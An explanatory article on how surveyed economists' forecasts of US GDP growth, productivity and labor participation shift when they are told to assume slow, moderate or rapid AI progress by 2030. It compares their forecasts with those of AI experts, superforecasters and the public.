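# How economists' growth forecasts change when they are told to assume rapid AI progress

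## Growth rates, AI capability scenarios and conditional forecasts

When economists were told to assume that AI will surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, their median forecast of US economic growth in the late 2040s rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent a year. The forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026.

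Differences between growth rates are measured in percentage points. An increase from 2.5 to 3.5 percent is one percentage point, or 40 percent in relative terms. One point is large compared with what most technologies have added to a rich country's growth, but small compared with some economic models, in which growth exceeds 10 percent once machines can do most human work. It is unclear why economists who are told to assume such progress still forecast growth much closer to past rates than to the rates in those models.

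### What growth measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Forecasters usually mean real GDP, from which statisticians have removed the effect of rising prices, so that growth of 2 percent means 2 percent more output. Output grows either because people work more or because each hour of work yields more. With Y for output and L for hours worked,

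Y = (Y / L) × L

and, since the growth rate of a product is roughly the sum of the growth rates of its factors,

GDP growth ≈ growth of labor productivity + growth of labor

where labor productivity is output per hour worked. The baseline figures in the survey give a feel for the proportions. GDP grew by 2.39 percent a year in 2021–2025 and labor productivity by about 1.94 percent, which leaves a little under half a point for labor. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, splits its own forecast in much the same way. CBO (2026) expects the output that the economy can sustain to grow by 2.1 percent a year in 2026–2030 and by 1.8 percent in 2031–2036. In its projections generative AI helps productivity, but CBO expects slow growth in the supply of labor to offset the gain.

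The amount of labor in the economy depends partly on the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who work or look for work, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025. AI could push labor growth and productivity growth, which add up to GDP growth, in opposite directions. If participation fell from 62 to 59 percent over five years while the adult population and hours per worker stayed the same, labor would shrink by about 1 percent a year. Productivity would then have to grow a percentage point faster to keep GDP growth unchanged. So a forecaster could expect ordinary GDP growth and still expect large changes in who works.

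Labor productivity has sources of its own. An hour of work may yield more because the employer has bought more machines, or because the firm gets more out of the people and machines it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, rises only in the latter case. The standard accounting is

growth of labor productivity ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked)

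If the owners of capital receive 40 percent of national income, for example, 1 percent more capital per hour worked adds about 0.4 percent to output per hour. In the survey's baseline, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.97 percent a year, half as fast as labor productivity. The distinction between capital and TFP matters for AI because a new data center adds to the country's capital even if no one has yet found a better way to use it.

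This accounting doesn't limit how fast the economy can grow. If machines did nearly all the work, output per remaining hour of human labor could rise enormously and the sum would still hold.

### How small differences compound

An economy that grows at a steady yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The table shows the doubling times for the two median forecasts and for a rate like those the more dramatic models produce.

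| Yearly growth | Years until output doubles | Output after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 28 | 1.9 |
| 3.5 percent | 20 | 2.4 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 10.8 |

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes output only about 5 percent larger after five years, and an ordinary recession could erase that gain. The gap widens over decades. Karger and colleagues extend the economists' forecasts to 2050 and get an economy of $54.7 trillion with rapid AI progress, compared with $43.7 trillion without that assumption. The difference is 25 percent, or roughly what the United States has added since 2016, but it is far smaller than the tenfold expansion in the last row.

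### What counts as modest

U.S. growth averaged 2.39 percent a year in 2021–2025, which is low by the country's historical standards. The economist James Hamilton gives the average since 1947 as 3.1 percent in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). During the postwar boom, from 1951 to 1973, the average was 4.06 percent. Total growth of 3.5 percent would therefore be above the long-run average but below the boom's. The comparison is more favorable per person because the population grows more slowly now than it did then, and Karger and colleagues point out that rapid AI progress could bring faster growth per person than the postwar decades did.

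The computer and internet boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points to yearly TFP growth, according to an estimate by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh that Karger and colleagues cite. Under the assumption of rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast of TFP growth for the late 2020s is about one percentage point above its recent baseline, so they expect AI to add over 50% more than that boom did. Their growth forecasts are modest only relative to the AI progress they were told to assume.

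Most government and private forecasts are lower than the surveyed economists' 2.5 percent. For 2025–2029, eight of the nine that Karger and colleagues collected lay between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year. The exception, at 2.8 percent, came from the White House budget office. CBO expects 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, and AI accounts for only 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth in that figure, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Private forecasters have since become slightly more optimistic. The 32 who answered the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* predicted growth of between 2.1 and 2.4 percent for each year from 2026 to 2029, which is closer to the surveyed economists' forecast.

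The latest official data are stronger still. US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. One good quarter is weak evidence about a five-year average, because these rates can change a lot between quarters and are revised. The rate was 2.2 percent in the previous quarter, and the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent.

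The third quarter's growth is even weaker evidence that AI has made the economy more productive. AI spending was a large part of that growth, but Econbrowser notes that much of the spending went on imported goods, which reduces its net contribution. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far, and they trace the recent pickup in productivity to causes that probably predate generative AI.

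### Two questions inside one forecast

An ordinary growth forecast is unconditional, meaning that it reflects everything the forecaster believes, including how likely each pace of AI progress is. This makes it hard to interpret, because two economists can forecast the same 2.5 percent growth for very different reasons. One may think AI progress is about to stall, while the other thinks AI will soon outdo people at almost everything, with little effect on the economy.

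Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity have the same problem. Daron Acemoglu, in 2024, put the gain at 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year, and in the same year Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put it at 0.68. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two side by side. Both multiply the same four quantities:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate × average cost saving × labor's share of value added

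Acemoglu's inputs are 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent, which multiply to a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel use 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent and get 6.8 percent. The largest source of the gap is the share of tasks exposed to AI (20 versus 60 percent), which is mostly a disagreement about what AI can do. They also disagree about the share of those tasks worth automating (23 versus 50 percent), which depends on wages, prices and the habits of firms. Someone who saw only the two final figures could not tell how much of the gap comes from assumptions about AI capability and how much from assumptions about economics.

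A conditional forecast separates expectations about AI progress from expectations about its effect on growth. The forecaster assumes that a given scenario comes true and estimates growth under it. Karger and colleagues used three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid, each describing what AI can do by the end of 2030. They asked for growth "in 2030" and "in 2050", meaning average annual growth over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The scenarios describe only capability, not adoption. A robot that could work in any factory might still go unused while regulators, insurers and managers decided whether to accept it, and each respondent had to judge how long that delay would last. The conditional forecasts therefore still combine judgments about how quickly firms and households will adopt the technology and how much it will raise output once they do.

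The pieces should fit together. A forecaster who gives a probability to each scenario, and a growth rate within each, has implicitly given an overall forecast, which is the average of the three rates with the probabilities as weights. For growth in 2030 the economists' median rates were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent, and their average probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent:

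0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

This matches the unconditional forecast they gave, partly because Karger and colleagues checked every respondent's answers for consistency and invited people to revise the ones that clashed. The match therefore doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, only that they are consistent with one another.

The averaging rule holds exactly for means, but the survey asked for medians, the values that growth is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The difference is slight when the rates are as close together as these. But suppose an economist keeps the same probabilities and expects growth of 10 percent, rather than 3.3, under rapid progress. Her mean forecast jumps to about 3.4 percent, while her median may rise by only a few tenths of a point, because she still sees a six-in-seven chance of one of the milder scenarios. An economist can therefore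 give an unconditional median near the historical rate and still expect rapid AI progress to raise growth dramatically, which only the conditional question can reveal.

Karger and colleagues warn against treating the gap between growth forecasts in two scenarios as a measure of AI's effect alone, because assuming rapid AI progress also means assuming the conditions that tend to come with it. If rapid progress has happened by 2030, for example, investors probably kept paying for data centers and nothing cut off the supply of chips, and those conditions affect growth too.

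### Three explanations for a small response

The economists could have reasoned in at least three ways that would raise their growth forecasts by about one point, and each should produce a different pattern in the data.

The most straightforward explanation is that the economists believe in bottlenecks. They may accept the scenario but think that the scarcity of some input or task will limit output however much the rest improves, or that diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to wide use, will take decades. If so, their written reasons should name particular constraints, and economists who see fewer constraints should forecast faster growth. If slow diffusion is the main obstacle, the scenario should also change their forecasts clearly more for 2050 than for 2030, since by then the technology will have had twenty years to spread.

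Another possibility is that respondents resist the premise and answer as if the scenario were weaker or less likely than the question says, for example by assuming that robots lag behind software. If so, their forecasts might rise as real progress makes the scenario easier to believe. People who think rapid progress is unlikely should also forecast less growth under the scenario than people who expect such progress, although general optimism about technology could produce the same pattern.

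The economists may instead have anchored on past growth, meaning that seeing the historical figures pulled their estimates towards them. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility because the survey's web pages displayed historical data prominently. Anchored forecasts should cluster around the displayed rate regardless of the respondent's expertise, and they should shift when the display or the form of the question changes. They should also fit poorly with the reasons respondents give, so that someone might describe an upheaval and then forecast 3 percent growth.

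One economist could do all three, doubting the scenario a little, thinking of electricity grids, and glancing at the chart before answering. How to interpret the 3.5 percent forecast depends on how much each explanation contributes. To the extent that bottlenecks explain it, the forecast is a judgment about an economy with extremely capable AI. To the extent that resistance does, it is a judgment about a milder future than the scenario described. Anchoring would make it partly a reflection of past US growth.

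## The 2025–26 survey: what economists were told to assume and how far their forecasts moved

Earlier expert surveys covered either AI or the economy and rarely asked for numerical estimates linking the two. Karger and colleagues mention one in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated when AI would outperform people at all tasks, with a median answer of 2047. In another, the Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Most expected AI to help productivity but were unsure how much. The 2025–26 survey linked the two subjects by asking economists to forecast growth rates under stated levels of AI progress.

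### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the survey jointly with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. They invited economists who had published on AI, economists who worked on growth or technology more broadly, and famous economists, including every Nobel laureate in economics. The first two groups were limited to economists with a doctorate, a job at an organization based in one of the mostly rich OECD countries, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions.

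Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, including both economists and AI specialists, and 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. Ninety of the 147 were economists. Karger and colleagues then checked who met the entry criteria and kept 69, of whom 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on AI. Only two came from the group of famous economists, from which they had planned to recruit 50, so the survey provides almost no evidence about what the profession's best-known members think.

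The workload probably put many people off. Respondents needed eight hours on average to forecast more than a dozen economic outcomes, judge six policies and explain their reasoning. They received $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and could win one of ten $500 prizes for the best explanations. The prizes did not reward accuracy, and nobody can score the 2050 forecasts yet. Still, respondents who spent that long on the survey thought harder about their answers than people do in an ordinary poll.

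The economists who completed the survey also differed from the invited group as a whole. They were younger and more often male, and only 26 percent had more than twenty years of experience, compared with 57 percent of those invited. Although the survey was about the US economy, 60 percent of those who completed it were based in Europe and 35 percent in North America, while most of those invited were based in North America.

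To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave each economist a weight based on experience and region. The method, called raking, adjusts the weights until the sample has the right mix of experience, then does the same for region. Because the second adjustment slightly upsets the first, the cycle repeats until both mixes are right. The median forecast is then the rate with half of the total weight at or below it. The respondent with the largest weight counts about thirteen times as much as the one with the smallest, and about four times as much as the average respondent. Unless otherwise noted, the economists' forecasts below use these weights.

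### What the scenarios described

The scenarios consist mostly of examples covering research, problem-solving, creativity, robotics and agency (the survey's term for the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision).

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but few new ideas | Automated labs, with human assistants, quickly improve solar cells | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
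| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality, with the film contract negotiated |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere | Cars go anywhere a human driver can | Cars also manage rough country and are 99.9 percent safer than human drivers |
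| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

In the rapid scenario, AI also outperforms call-center staff, paralegals and bookkeepers, and it can run a publishing house or a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive could. Robots in advanced factories handle the tasks that need the most dexterity. People still matter, mainly for setting the overall direction.

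In their paper, Karger and colleagues summarize the scenario as AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenario itself describes AI that can compete with and surpass the best human minds and workers, and respondents had to generalize from its examples. It doesn't mention nursing or construction, for instance, so an economist could accept every example and still picture an economy with plenty of work that machines do badly.

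A capability counts only if the computing costs no more than a human professional would have earned in 2025 for the same amount of time, and the system is typically at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. This rules out one common reason for doubt, that a system may work in a demonstration but cost too much to use. But the rule doesn't limit other costs, such as the price of a robot's body, and it requires only that a capable system exists, not that factories can build many of them. An economist could therefore accept the rapid scenario in full and still expect useful robots to be scarce in 2035.

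Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly AI would be adopted, and the scenarios stop at the end of 2030. To forecast growth in the late 2040s, respondents also had to decide whether AI would keep improving for another two decades or stay roughly at its 2030 level.

The survey asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matches the world, and to estimate the probability that each scenario would receive the most votes. Respondents also saw the results of an earlier survey, in which experts had expected about 22 percent of such a panel to choose rapid progress. The economists were more skeptical. Their average probability for rapid progress was 14 percent and the median was 10 percent, so most of them were asked to assume a scenario they considered unlikely.

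### What the growth question asked

The question asked for "the annualized change, in percent, in the real Gross Domestic Product" of the United States over two periods, one from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and the other from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. For the earlier period the formula is

annualized change = (real GDP in 2030 / real GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1

which is the steady yearly rate that would produce the same total growth.

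Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile growth forecasts for both the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. The 50th percentile is the respondent's median forecast. Respondents saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be lower than their 10th percentile forecast, and the same chance that it would be higher than their 90th. For the slow and moderate scenarios, they gave only the median. Respondents who thought that human economic activity might cease altogether could enter minus 100 percent.

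The 2030 forecast is a weak test of what economists think advanced AI would do, because the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030 and the growth period ends almost a year earlier. The first year of that period was also nearly over when the survey opened. Even an economist who expected growth to change as soon as the scenario arrived could include only the effects of AI progress leading up to it.

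A modest five-year average can also hide a sharp acceleration. Suppose that growth stays at 2.4 percent through 2027. To average 3.3 percent over the whole period, the economists' median under rapid progress, the economy would have to grow by about 4.7 percent a year in 2028 and 2029:

1.033⁵ ≈ 1.024³ × 1.047²

That is faster than the average of the postwar boom. The 2050 question doesn't have this problem, because by 2045 the capabilities in the scenario would have existed for at least fourteen years.

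### How far the growth forecasts moved

The table gives the economists' forecasts of yearly GDP growth in percent. The middle half is the range of answers after leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. The last column shows the economists' median 10th percentile forecast and median 90th percentile forecast, so it describes how uncertain a typical economist is.

| Period and assumption | Median | Middle half of answers | 10th and 90th percentile forecasts |
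|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, unconditional | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 and 4.0 |
| 2030, slow progress | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.2 | not asked |
| 2030, moderate progress | 2.6 | 2.2 to 3.0 | not asked |
| 2030, rapid progress | 3.3 | 2.9 to 4.5 | 1.2 and 5.5 |
| 2050, unconditional | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 0.4 and 5.0 |
| 2050, slow progress | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.5 | not asked |
| 2050, moderate progress | 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.3 | not asked |
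| 2050, rapid progress | 3.5 | 3.0 to 4.5 | 1.0 and 7.0 |

Assuming rapid progress raises the median growth forecast above the unconditional one by 0.8 percentage points for 2030 and by 1 point for 2050. These differences understate how much the economists think AI matters, because their unconditional forecasts already factor in considerable AI progress. On average, they saw a 61 percent chance of at least moderate progress. Compared with the slow scenario, in which AI is little more than a capable assistant, rapid progress adds 1.3 points in 2030 and 1.5 points in 2050.

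The increase is also surprisingly even. For 2050, going from slow to moderate progress adds 0.8 points, and going from moderate to rapid adds 0.7. In the growth models that Karger and colleagues describe as most optimistic, growth takes off once AI can do both production and research, because more output pays for more machines and the machines produce more ideas. If the median economist expected anything like that feedback, the second step should be much larger than the first.

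The scenario changes the 2050 forecast only slightly more than the 2030 forecast, which counts against slow diffusion as the main obstacle. But the survey did not cover growth between 2030 and 2044. An economist who expected firms to adopt AI mostly in the 2030s could forecast very fast growth in that decade and near-normal growth by 2045, and her two answers would match the medians in the table.

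As for 2030, the scenario forecasts for 2050 are consistent with the scenario probabilities. Their weighted average is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6

which is close to the stated 2.5. The calculation also shows how little the unconditional forecast depends on rapid progress. If the economists had expected no more growth under rapid progress than under moderate progress, the average would have fallen by only 0.1 points.

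Of the 66 economists whose 2030 growth forecasts remained in the analysis, 16 expected growth of at least 5 percent under rapid progress, a sizable minority that the medians don't show.

In their abstract, Karger and colleagues report that "experts" expect growth of around 4 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. That figure pools the economists with AI company employees and AI policy researchers, who expect faster growth. The economists' median, given in the table, is 3.5 percent.

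### Productivity, work and the size of the economy

Economists also changed their forecasts for productivity and work. In the table, "participation" means the labor force participation rate, and "labor share" means the share of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. All figures are medians, in percent.

| | Recent value | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
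|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 0.97 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.94 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Participation | 62.6 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| Labor share | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |

When the economists assume rapid progress, their forecasts for 2050 rise by 1.5 points for labor productivity growth and by one point for TFP growth. By the accounting explained earlier, the remaining half point comes from more capital per hour worked. So they expect about two thirds of the extra productivity growth to come from using people and machines better, and a third from having more machines.

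It may seem strange that productivity grows by 4.0 percent a year in the rapid scenario while GDP grows by only 3.5 percent. The explanation is mostly that fewer people work. If participation falls from 59.3 percent in 2030 to 55.0 percent in 2050, the labor force shrinks by about 0.4 percent a year relative to the adult population:

GDP growth ≈ 4.0 − 0.4 = 3.6 percent

The remaining tenth of a point is unsurprising because the calculation leaves out changes in population and working hours. The productivity question also covers only nonfarm businesses, while GDP covers the whole economy.

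In the unconditional forecasts, productivity and GDP both grow by 2.5 percent a year even though participation falls by about 0.2 percent a year, so something else, such as population growth, has to add 0.2 points. Adding the same 0.2 points to the rapid scenario would give GDP growth of about 3.8 percent. The economists' GDP forecast rises by roughly 0.3 points less than their productivity and participation forecasts imply, which makes their GDP answers more cautious. A gap of this size proves little, however, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up.

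The economists expect most people who stop working to leave the labor force. Their median forecast for the unemployment rate, which counts only people looking for a job, is 6 percent under rapid progress in both 2030 and 2050. By comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, Karger and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of the projected fall in participation, or roughly 10 million workers, to AI. Most of the rest reflects trends such as the aging of the population. Economists who expected fast growth also expected more people to stop working. Among those who forecast growth of at least 5 percent in 2030 under rapid progress, the median forecast for the 2050 participation rate was 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent among the others.

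To project the size of the economy in 2050, Karger and colleagues assume that growth moves in a straight line from its 2030 rate to its 2050 rate. With the rounded medians, the economy grows by a factor of

1.033⁵ × 1.034¹⁵ × 1.035⁵ ≈ 2.31

under rapid progress and by a factor of 1.025²⁵ ≈ 1.85 in the unconditional forecast. Starting from about $23.6 trillion, this comes close to their published totals of $54.7 trillion and $43.7 trillion. The slow scenario, at 2.0 percent throughout, would give about $38.7 trillion. An economy with rapid AI progress would therefore be about 40 percent larger than one in which AI progress is slow.

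The $54.7 trillion figure depends heavily on the straight-line assumption. If growth instead jumped to 6 percent a year in the 2030s and then returned to the projected path, the 2050 economy would be worth about $70 trillion, even though the economists' answers for 2030 and 2050 would be the same. The figure is better read as an illustration of compounding than as the economists' prediction.

Ordinary households would see much less of this growth. The economists' median forecast for the typical household's inflation-adjusted income in 2050 is about $93,000 in the unconditional case and $100,000 with rapid progress, a difference of 7 percent. The falling labor share explains part of this. If the economy is 25 percent larger but workers receive 45 percent of output instead of 50, their total pay is only about 12 percent higher. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own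 80 percent of all wealth by then, up from 71 percent in 2023.

Respondents forecast that typical income would rise by only 24 percent between 2023 and 2050 while the economy more than doubled, which is harder to explain. They may expect extreme inequality, or they may have based each forecast on that measure's history without checking whether the forecasts fit together.

### How much the sample and the weights matter

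The weights have a large effect on the main result. Without them, the economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress is 3.5 percent for 2030 and 4.0 percent for 2050, while the unconditional forecasts stay at 2.5 percent. Assuming rapid progress therefore raises the 2050 forecast by 1.0 points with the weights and 1.5 points without them, a half-point difference that is large relative to the increase itself. Karger and colleagues describe the changes to the GDP forecasts as small to moderate, which is fair relative to how uncertain each economist is.

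The difference arises because the weights give more influence to experienced and North American economists, who seem to expect less growth from rapid AI progress than the others. But they apparently expect a larger loss of work, since the weights lower the participation forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 58 to 55 percent.

Without the weights, rapid progress adds 1.0 points to forecast growth in 2030 and 1.5 in 2050. With them, it adds 0.8 and 1.0. The larger rise in the unweighted figures also fits a slowly spreading technology better, but neither set is conclusive, because the difference depends on how much a few senior economists should count.

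With fewer than 70 respondents, chance also affects the medians. To estimate how much, we can draw thousands of new samples at random from the existing answers and calculate the median of each. For growth in 2050 under rapid progress, 95 percent of these medians lie between 3.0 and 4.0 percent. For the unconditional forecast, they lie between 2.1 and 3.0 percent. Because the same people answered both questions, the survey probably measures the difference between the answers more precisely than these ranges suggest, but it can't distinguish well between a difference of 0.75 percentage points and one of 1.25.

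The consistency checks also changed the results. After respondents had a chance to revise their answers, Karger's team dropped forecasts that still failed the most basic test, that the unconditional forecast lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. These changes lowered the median forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5 to 3.3 percent. In the survey's policy section, economists forecast growth under rapid progress assuming the government adopted none of six proposed policies, and the median was 3.0 percent. They thought most of those policies would do little for growth and were unlikely to pass, so the policies can hardly explain the difference. The forecasts seem to vary by a few tenths of a point depending on how the question is asked and how the answers are processed.

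Economists chose whether to spend eight hours thinking about AI, and those who find the subject important were probably more willing. Weighting can't correct for this. AI specialists made up 22 percent of those invited but 35 percent of respondents, and the weights don't adjust for the difference. If economists who are more interested in AI also expect more from it, the profession as a whole would forecast even less growth than the survey found. It could also forecast more, since some of the economists who know AI best are skeptical of its effect on growth.

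Despite these limitations, the survey is a reasonable source by the standards of the field, though the earlier surveys were weak. The Marginal Revolution post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) predicted that the survey would remain the best set of estimates for some time. The evidence supports a shift in forecasts of around one percentage point, but it is not precise enough to justify a second decimal place.

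### Whether the response is modest

One percentage point is tiny compared with the more dramatic forecasts. Karger and colleagues contrast it with a tenfold increase in growth, to around 30 percent a year, which Tom Davidson discussed in 2021. A growth model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, reaches 15 percent in its extreme scenario.

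For 2045–2049, the economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year under rapid progress. That is more than double either of the two official long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues found, which were 1.3 and 1.6 percent. It would also be unusual by recent standards, since Karger and colleagues report that the last ten-year period in which US growth exceeded that rate ended in 2001.

About half of the gap between the economists' rapid-progress forecast of 3.5 percent and the official forecasts remains when they are not told to assume rapid progress. Their unconditional forecast for 2050 is about a percentage point higher than the official ones, and their slow-progress forecast, 2.0 percent, is also above both. Either these economists expect a fair amount of growth from AI that only assists people, or they are more optimistic about the US economy for other reasons. If they are more optimistic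 for other reasons, AI does not explain the whole gap.

An economist could also take explosive growth seriously and give a cautious median forecast. In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, reviewed the arguments for growth far above historical rates. They gave such growth roughly even odds by 2100, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. Someone who believes this could reasonably give a median forecast without explosive growth in the late 2040s. The 90th percentile forecasts are a better guide to whether the surveyed economists share that view. Under rapid progress, the typical economist sees only a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 7 percent a year, less than half the rate in the extreme scenario of Jones and colleagues.

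## The February 2026 repeat, and how other groups answered

The 69 economists were willing to spend eight hours on a survey, so their views might not be typical of other economists, let alone of other people. Another panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), helps to check this. LEAP sends its members new questions about AI every month. From February 9 to March 2, 2026, they answered a shortened version of the survey, with the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and questions on GDP growth, labor force participation and wealth inequality. The February figures below come from an appendix to Karger and colleagues' paper, which compares the two sets of answers.

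### A second panel of economists

The 54 economists in LEAP gave median growth forecasts under rapid progress of 3.0 percent for 2030 and 4.0 percent for 2050, compared with 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the first survey. The 4.0 percent forecast is at the upper edge of the range that chance alone could produce in the first survey, and it equals that survey's unweighted median.

LEAP's economists also gave a higher unconditional forecast for 2050, 3.0 percent compared with 2.5 in the first survey, so assuming rapid progress raised the median by one percentage point in both surveys. The difference between the slow and rapid scenarios was also the same, at 1.5 points.

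For 2030, rapid progress added only 0.5 points to the LEAP economists' unconditional forecast, compared with 0.8 in the first survey. Their response therefore doubled between the two forecast dates, whereas in the first survey it barely grew. A growing response would make sense if the economists expect AI to spread slowly, but with panels this small, the difference between the surveys is only weak evidence for that explanation.

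The two panels disagreed more about how fast AI will progress. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent probability, compared with 10 percent in the first survey, and the slow scenario 25 percent, compared with 40. If doubts about the premise were holding down the growth forecasts, economists who find rapid progress twice as likely should expect noticeably more growth from it. The LEAP economists didn't, after adjusting for their higher unconditional forecast. This is only moderate evidence that such doubts weren't holding the forecasts down, because even the LEAP economists thought rapid progress unlikely and the panels differ in other ways.

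LEAP began with 68 economists, of whom 54 were professors and 30 worked at one of the top 50 economics institutions. They had a median of 2,200 citations, while 42 percent of the economists in the first survey had fewer than 1,000. LEAP's members had been answering questions about AI since the summer of 2025. They all answered the growth questions within three weeks, near the end of the first survey's five-month run, so they had seen more recent AI progress than economists who answered the first survey in October.

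The wording of the probability question may matter too. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, criticized a question from an earlier wave of LEAP, which asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. That isn't the same as asking how likely the scenario is. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15 percent to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then

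0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 15 = 21.5 percent

which is more than twice the probability she gives the scenario. titotal suspects that many respondents answered a simpler question than the one on the page, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. If the February wave kept the earlier wording, the doubling from 10 to 20 percent could be partly an artifact. The growth forecasts don't have this problem, since they ask for a growth rate and not for the opinions of a future panel.

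### AI experts, computer scientists, superforecasters and the public

People outside economics answered the same questions in both surveys. "AI experts" here means people who work at AI companies or research AI policy. Only LEAP included computer scientists, who are a separate group. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and most of them finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

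The table gives growth forecasts under rapid progress, in percent a year. A quarter of each group gave a forecast at or above the figure in the "top quarter" column. The last column is each group's median 90th percentile forecast.

| Group | 2030, median | 2030, top quarter | 2050, median | 2050, top quarter | 2050, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, first survey | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
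| Economists, LEAP | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| AI experts, first survey | 3.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| AI experts, LEAP | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Computer scientists, LEAP | 5.0 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Superforecasters, first survey | 3.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Superforecasters, LEAP | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Public, first survey | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
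| Public, LEAP | 3.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

No group's median comes close to 10 percent. Superforecasters, most of whom are not economists, forecast about as much growth as the economists do, and the public expects only slightly more. Professional training in economics alone therefore can't explain why the typical forecast is low.

Training may still explain part of the difference. Assuming rapid progress adds 3 percentage points to the median 2050 growth forecast of LEAP's AI experts, three times as much as for its economists. A quarter of the AI experts in each survey forecast growth of at least 10 percent, so explosive growth is a common view among people who work on AI, though a minority one. The two groups differ even more on extreme outcomes. A quarter of LEAP's AI experts saw at least a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 16.9 percent a year, compared with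 9.3 percent for the same share of its economists. Growth in the extreme scenario of Jones and colleagues is 15 percent.

Economists and superforecasters also differed in a way the medians don't show. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's three percentile forecasts and averaged these distributions within each group. In the first survey, the superforecasters' averaged distribution put a higher probability on growth above 10 percent under rapid progress than the economists' did, even for 2030. In LEAP, however, the superforecasters' typical 90th percentile forecast for 2050 was slightly lower than the economists', so it is doubtful whether superforecasters in general consider explosive growth more likely than economists do.

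The respondents with the highest unconditional forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an aging population and political trouble. According to Karger and colleagues, some also questioned whether US GDP would still mean much in such a world, asking, for example, whether statisticians would count output produced in space or whether the United States would still exist. Someone with these doubts could expect enormous change and still have little idea which growth rate to enter.

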